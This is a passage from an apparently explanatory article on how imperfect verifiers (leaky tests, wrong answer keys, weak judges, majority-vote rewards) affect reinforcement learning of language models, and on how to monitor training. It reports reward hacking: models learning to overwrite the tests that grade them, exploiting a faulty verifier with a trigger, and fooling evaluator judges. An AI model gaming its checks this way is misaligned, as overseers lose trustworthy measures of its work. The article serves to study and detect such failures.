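A word that always satisfies the verifier works on every question, so each success reinforces the same habit. A gap in one task's tests helps only on that task, so with the leaky tests there was no single habit for training to reinforce. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, and a search for tricks aimed at the tests found none. The untrained models had already made the same kinds of mistake, and the tests failed to screen them out.

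The leaky tests also kept accepting correct programs. When right and wrong programs both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not push the model towards either. Training favours wrong programs alone only when every passing attempt at a task is wrong. This happened in about 12% of groups with at least one passing attempt, as judged by the extra tests, which also reject some correct code. Even then, the rewarded programs were genuine attempts that at worst contained a bug, and in the earlier programming experiment, training on nearly correct programs could still improve a model.

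The result covers small models, short programs and short runs. A stronger model might find a trick that works across many test suites, such as recognising the test inputs. Its errors would then be more like the injected words than like these scattered bugs.

### Wrong answer keys

Unlike a leaky test, a wrong answer key rejects the right answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) took 12,769 mathematics problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had answered incorrectly, used its wrong answers as the key, and trained the same model on these problems with GRPO.

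A model trained with every answer key wrong scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained with correct keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, another school competition. The average loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%. Rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box worked at least as well as training it with the wrong keys, so any gain from those keys probably came from learning the format.

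On a question with a wrong answer key, the TPR is zero and the FPR is the share of wrong answers that match the key. J is therefore negative on that question, even if it is positive over the whole dataset. The training reward did not reveal the problem, since it was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with the right ones. This happened because the model already tended to give the answers that the wrong keys rewarded.

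The model trained on wrong keys beat the original model on a single attempt, but it solved fewer problems than the original, by up to 6.1 points, when both had several attempts per problem. A developer who checked only single-attempt accuracy would have seen an improvement and missed that the model had become a worse source of samples for best-of-n or another round of filtering.

Zhu and Kang then tried five algorithms that might cope better with noise, with half of the keys wrong. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points across all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on correct keys. One of the algorithms corrects the rewards using the verifier's overall error rates, and it failed even when given the true rates. Overall rates do not identify which questions have a wrong key, and on those questions the reward favors wrong answers.

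Mistakes by human annotators had similar effects. Zhu and Kang took 600 questions from BIRD, a dataset for translating plain-language questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They trained five models with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters on either the original or the corrected questions. The models trained on the originals scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set. Larger models did not overcome the problem, and in this case correcting the annotations helped more than changing the algorithm.

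### Judge accuracy and the direction of training

Often the only figure developers have for a judge is its accuracy on a benchmark. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the trained model worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

Developers can't use these numbers as thresholds elsewhere, because accuracy depends partly on how many of the test answers are correct. If 80% are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 80% accurate, but its J is zero. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy means a J of 0.62, and random errors at that level should not reverse training. If the test set was roughly balanced, the decline suggests that the weaker judges made errors the model could exploit.

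Lv and colleagues found a different range for open-ended questions. Models trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat those trained with a 75%-accurate one by a net win rate of only 4%. Models trained with a 65%-accurate reward model trailed the best by 25%. That reward model also gave most responses similar scores, so low accuracy may not be the only cause of the gap.

A more accurate verifier can improve the trained model very little. In one case that Gupta and Joshi describe, a verifier far more accurate than a rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Benchmarks measure a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, which may contain few of the outputs that training makes common.

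### When the model's own votes are the reward

Some developers train without an answer key by rewarding attempts that agree with the model's most common answer. Others reward the model's confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards and found that accuracy rose and then fell with all of them. It also showed that these rewards all strengthen the preferences a model starts with, which helps when the preferred answer is right but hurts when it is wrong.

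Used as a verifier, majority voting accepts every correct answer and no wrong one when the most common answer to a question is right, so J is 1. If the most common answer is wrong, it accepts that answer and rejects every correct one. Suppose 10% of attempts at a question are right, 30% share one wrong answer, and 60% are scattered among other wrong answers. The majority label is wrong, but 60% of the rewards are right, because the scattered answers correctly receive zero. If training raises the shared wrong answer to 90% of attempts and leaves 7% scattered, only 7% of the rewards are right.

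Majority-vote training can start well and then fail because its rewards can be mostly correct at first, even when most of its labels are wrong, and then become less accurate. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which only 37% of the majority labels were correct at first, but 92% of the rewards were. In a majority-vote run by He and colleagues, according to the survey, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. Training collapsed by about step 1,000 even with their most stable settings.

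He and colleagues found that the timing of the collapse depended more on the model's initial preferences than on technical choices. Training on small datasets was safer and avoided collapse even when every initial majority vote was wrong, which supports using the method briefly on a specific set of problems. Letting the model check its answers instead of voting on them gave steady improvement without a collapse, though He and colleagues call this evidence preliminary.

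A little outside information can help a lot if researchers use it on the right problems. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted which problems to label, but not when they chose them at random. In another study, a proof checker tested each majority answer before it became a label. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained with the true answers.

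### Errors inherited from training data

A model trained on data filtered by an imperfect verifier can also carry a bad habit into later training. Khalifa and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi review, studied a puzzle task in which a model could overwrite the tests that graded it. They first fine-tuned six models on another model's solutions, 1.2% of which overwrote the tests. They then trained the six models by reinforcement learning.

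Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. The others, including Llama-3.1-8B, cheated little or not at all. Without the fine-tuning stage, two of eight models still learned the cheat, but their true performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

Even 1.2% may be enough to make an exploit easy to find. A model that copied the habit at that rate would show it about three times in every 256 outputs, so it would appear at every step of reinforcement learning. When the researchers filtered the fine-tuning data by true success instead of by the test result, the inherited cheating disappeared. For the same reason, it is worth checking accepted outputs in filtered self-training for repeated tricks, even when precision is high.

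### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Shao and colleagues in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The theory of Rad and colleagues predicts no systematic improvement when J is zero, as it is for random rewards.

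The gains mostly do not extend to other models. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that methods that train Qwen2.5 on noisy or random rewards do not transfer to Llama or OLMo. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewards unrelated to correctness helped a Llama model on only two types of task. The Qwen gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping strengthens the model's existing habit of reasoning in code, which works well on these problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* instead attributes it to test questions in the training data. Given 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group reports that the clipping effect is too small to guide learning and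 that some non-Qwen models improve too. These studies differ in models, prompts and clipping, so they do not settle the question.

MATH-500 scores can rise whatever the verifier does, so a higher score doesn't show that the verifier helped. This weakens the reassuring result on random flips, which came from a Qwen model and MATH-500. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use Qwen. Training runs with random rewards or format-only rewards are useful controls. If training with the real verifier does no better than these, its verdicts added nothing measurable. Problems written after the model's release give a cleaner test.

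### Monitoring a training run

A developer needs to measure accuracy with something other than the verifier, and to re-estimate the verifier's TPR and FPR on the current model's outputs. In filtered self-training, the natural time to do both is after sampling and before each new round of training.

The acceptance rate gives a free first check. If the error rates have not changed since the pilot, it implies a particular accuracy:

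implied accuracy = (acceptance rate − FPR) / J

Suppose the pilot gave a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and the verifier now accepts 80% of outputs. The implied accuracy is 0.7/0.8, or 88%. The developer labels 200 current outputs and finds that only 60% are correct. If the TPR is still 0.9, the FPR must have risen to 0.65:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.80

J has fallen from 0.8 to 0.25, and filtering would now raise the share of correct outputs only from 60% to 68%. The 80 wrong outputs in the sample are enough to detect this drop if they come from different problems, because we can then estimate the new FPR to within about 0.10.

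If the acceptance rate is above the pilot's TPR, the verifier's error rates have changed, which is a warning even without labels. The change may be harmless, for instance if the model has learned to write answers in a form the verifier recognises, but labels are needed to distinguish this from a spreading exploit.

#### A trusted score beside the training reward

The developer should also score held-out problems with the most reliable method available and plot this trusted score next to the training reward. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both, as well as accuracy over several attempts and the verifier's error rates at the start and end of training.

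A gap between the two curves is a warning sign if it widens because the training reward rises while the trusted score stalls or falls. A steady gap alone is not a reason to stop, since the training reward in the leaky-test study was 8.37 points too high throughout, with no measurable harm. With 500 held-out problems and accuracy near 50%, a single measurement has a margin of about 4 points, so one small drop in the trusted score may be chance. A second drop on the next check is a good reason to pause.

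The checks have to be frequent enough to catch trouble early, which in the experiments above appeared anywhere from about step 50 to step 450. A developer who checked only at the end would often find a ruined model and have to start again. Saving the model at each check lets the developer return to the version with the best trusted score. Because that version was chosen for its high score, a fair final estimate requires new problems.

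#### Changes on individual problems

A model can lose the ability to solve some problems without its average accuracy falling. Gupta and Joshi report a study of majority-vote training in which the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it on only 0.7%, while average single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. The models made up for the losses by becoming more consistent on problems they could already solve.

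A developer can detect this by keeping a fixed set of problems, sampling each one several times per round, and counting the problems that the model used to solve sometimes but now never solves. The developer can use the same records to find where the verifier is failing. If accepted outputs on a few problems are mostly wrong, removing those problems or repairing their tests may be enough. If the wrong outputs share a feature across many problems, the developer should stop training with that verifier.

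#### What a trusted check can and cannot repair

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasionally using an exact verifier could offset the errors of a faulty one during training. When they used it on one step in ten, most of the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. In the case where training had collapsed, this slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Preventing it required the exact verifier on every second step.

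Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger, and the faulty verifier's FPR still rose to 1, because they had learned to combine the trigger with correct working. When every attempt contains the trigger, the faulty verifier gives them all the same reward, so the model learns nothing from those steps, and nearly all the learning comes from the steps with the exact verifier. The model ends up accurate, but the faulty verifier can no longer filter its outputs.

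Retraining the verifier can reduce its errors but still leave it exploitable. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers fine-tuned on the exploits they had found. The average number of false positives in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original judge recurred. But a new search found other exploits that worked on 8.75% to 31% of attempts against the retrained judges.

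The trusted score can also be wrong if it comes from another language model. In one study from the survey, models trained against a reasoning judge learned to write answers that also got undeservedly high scores from the stronger judge used to evaluate them, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. For tasks without an exact check, people therefore still need to read some of the outputs that both judges rate highly.
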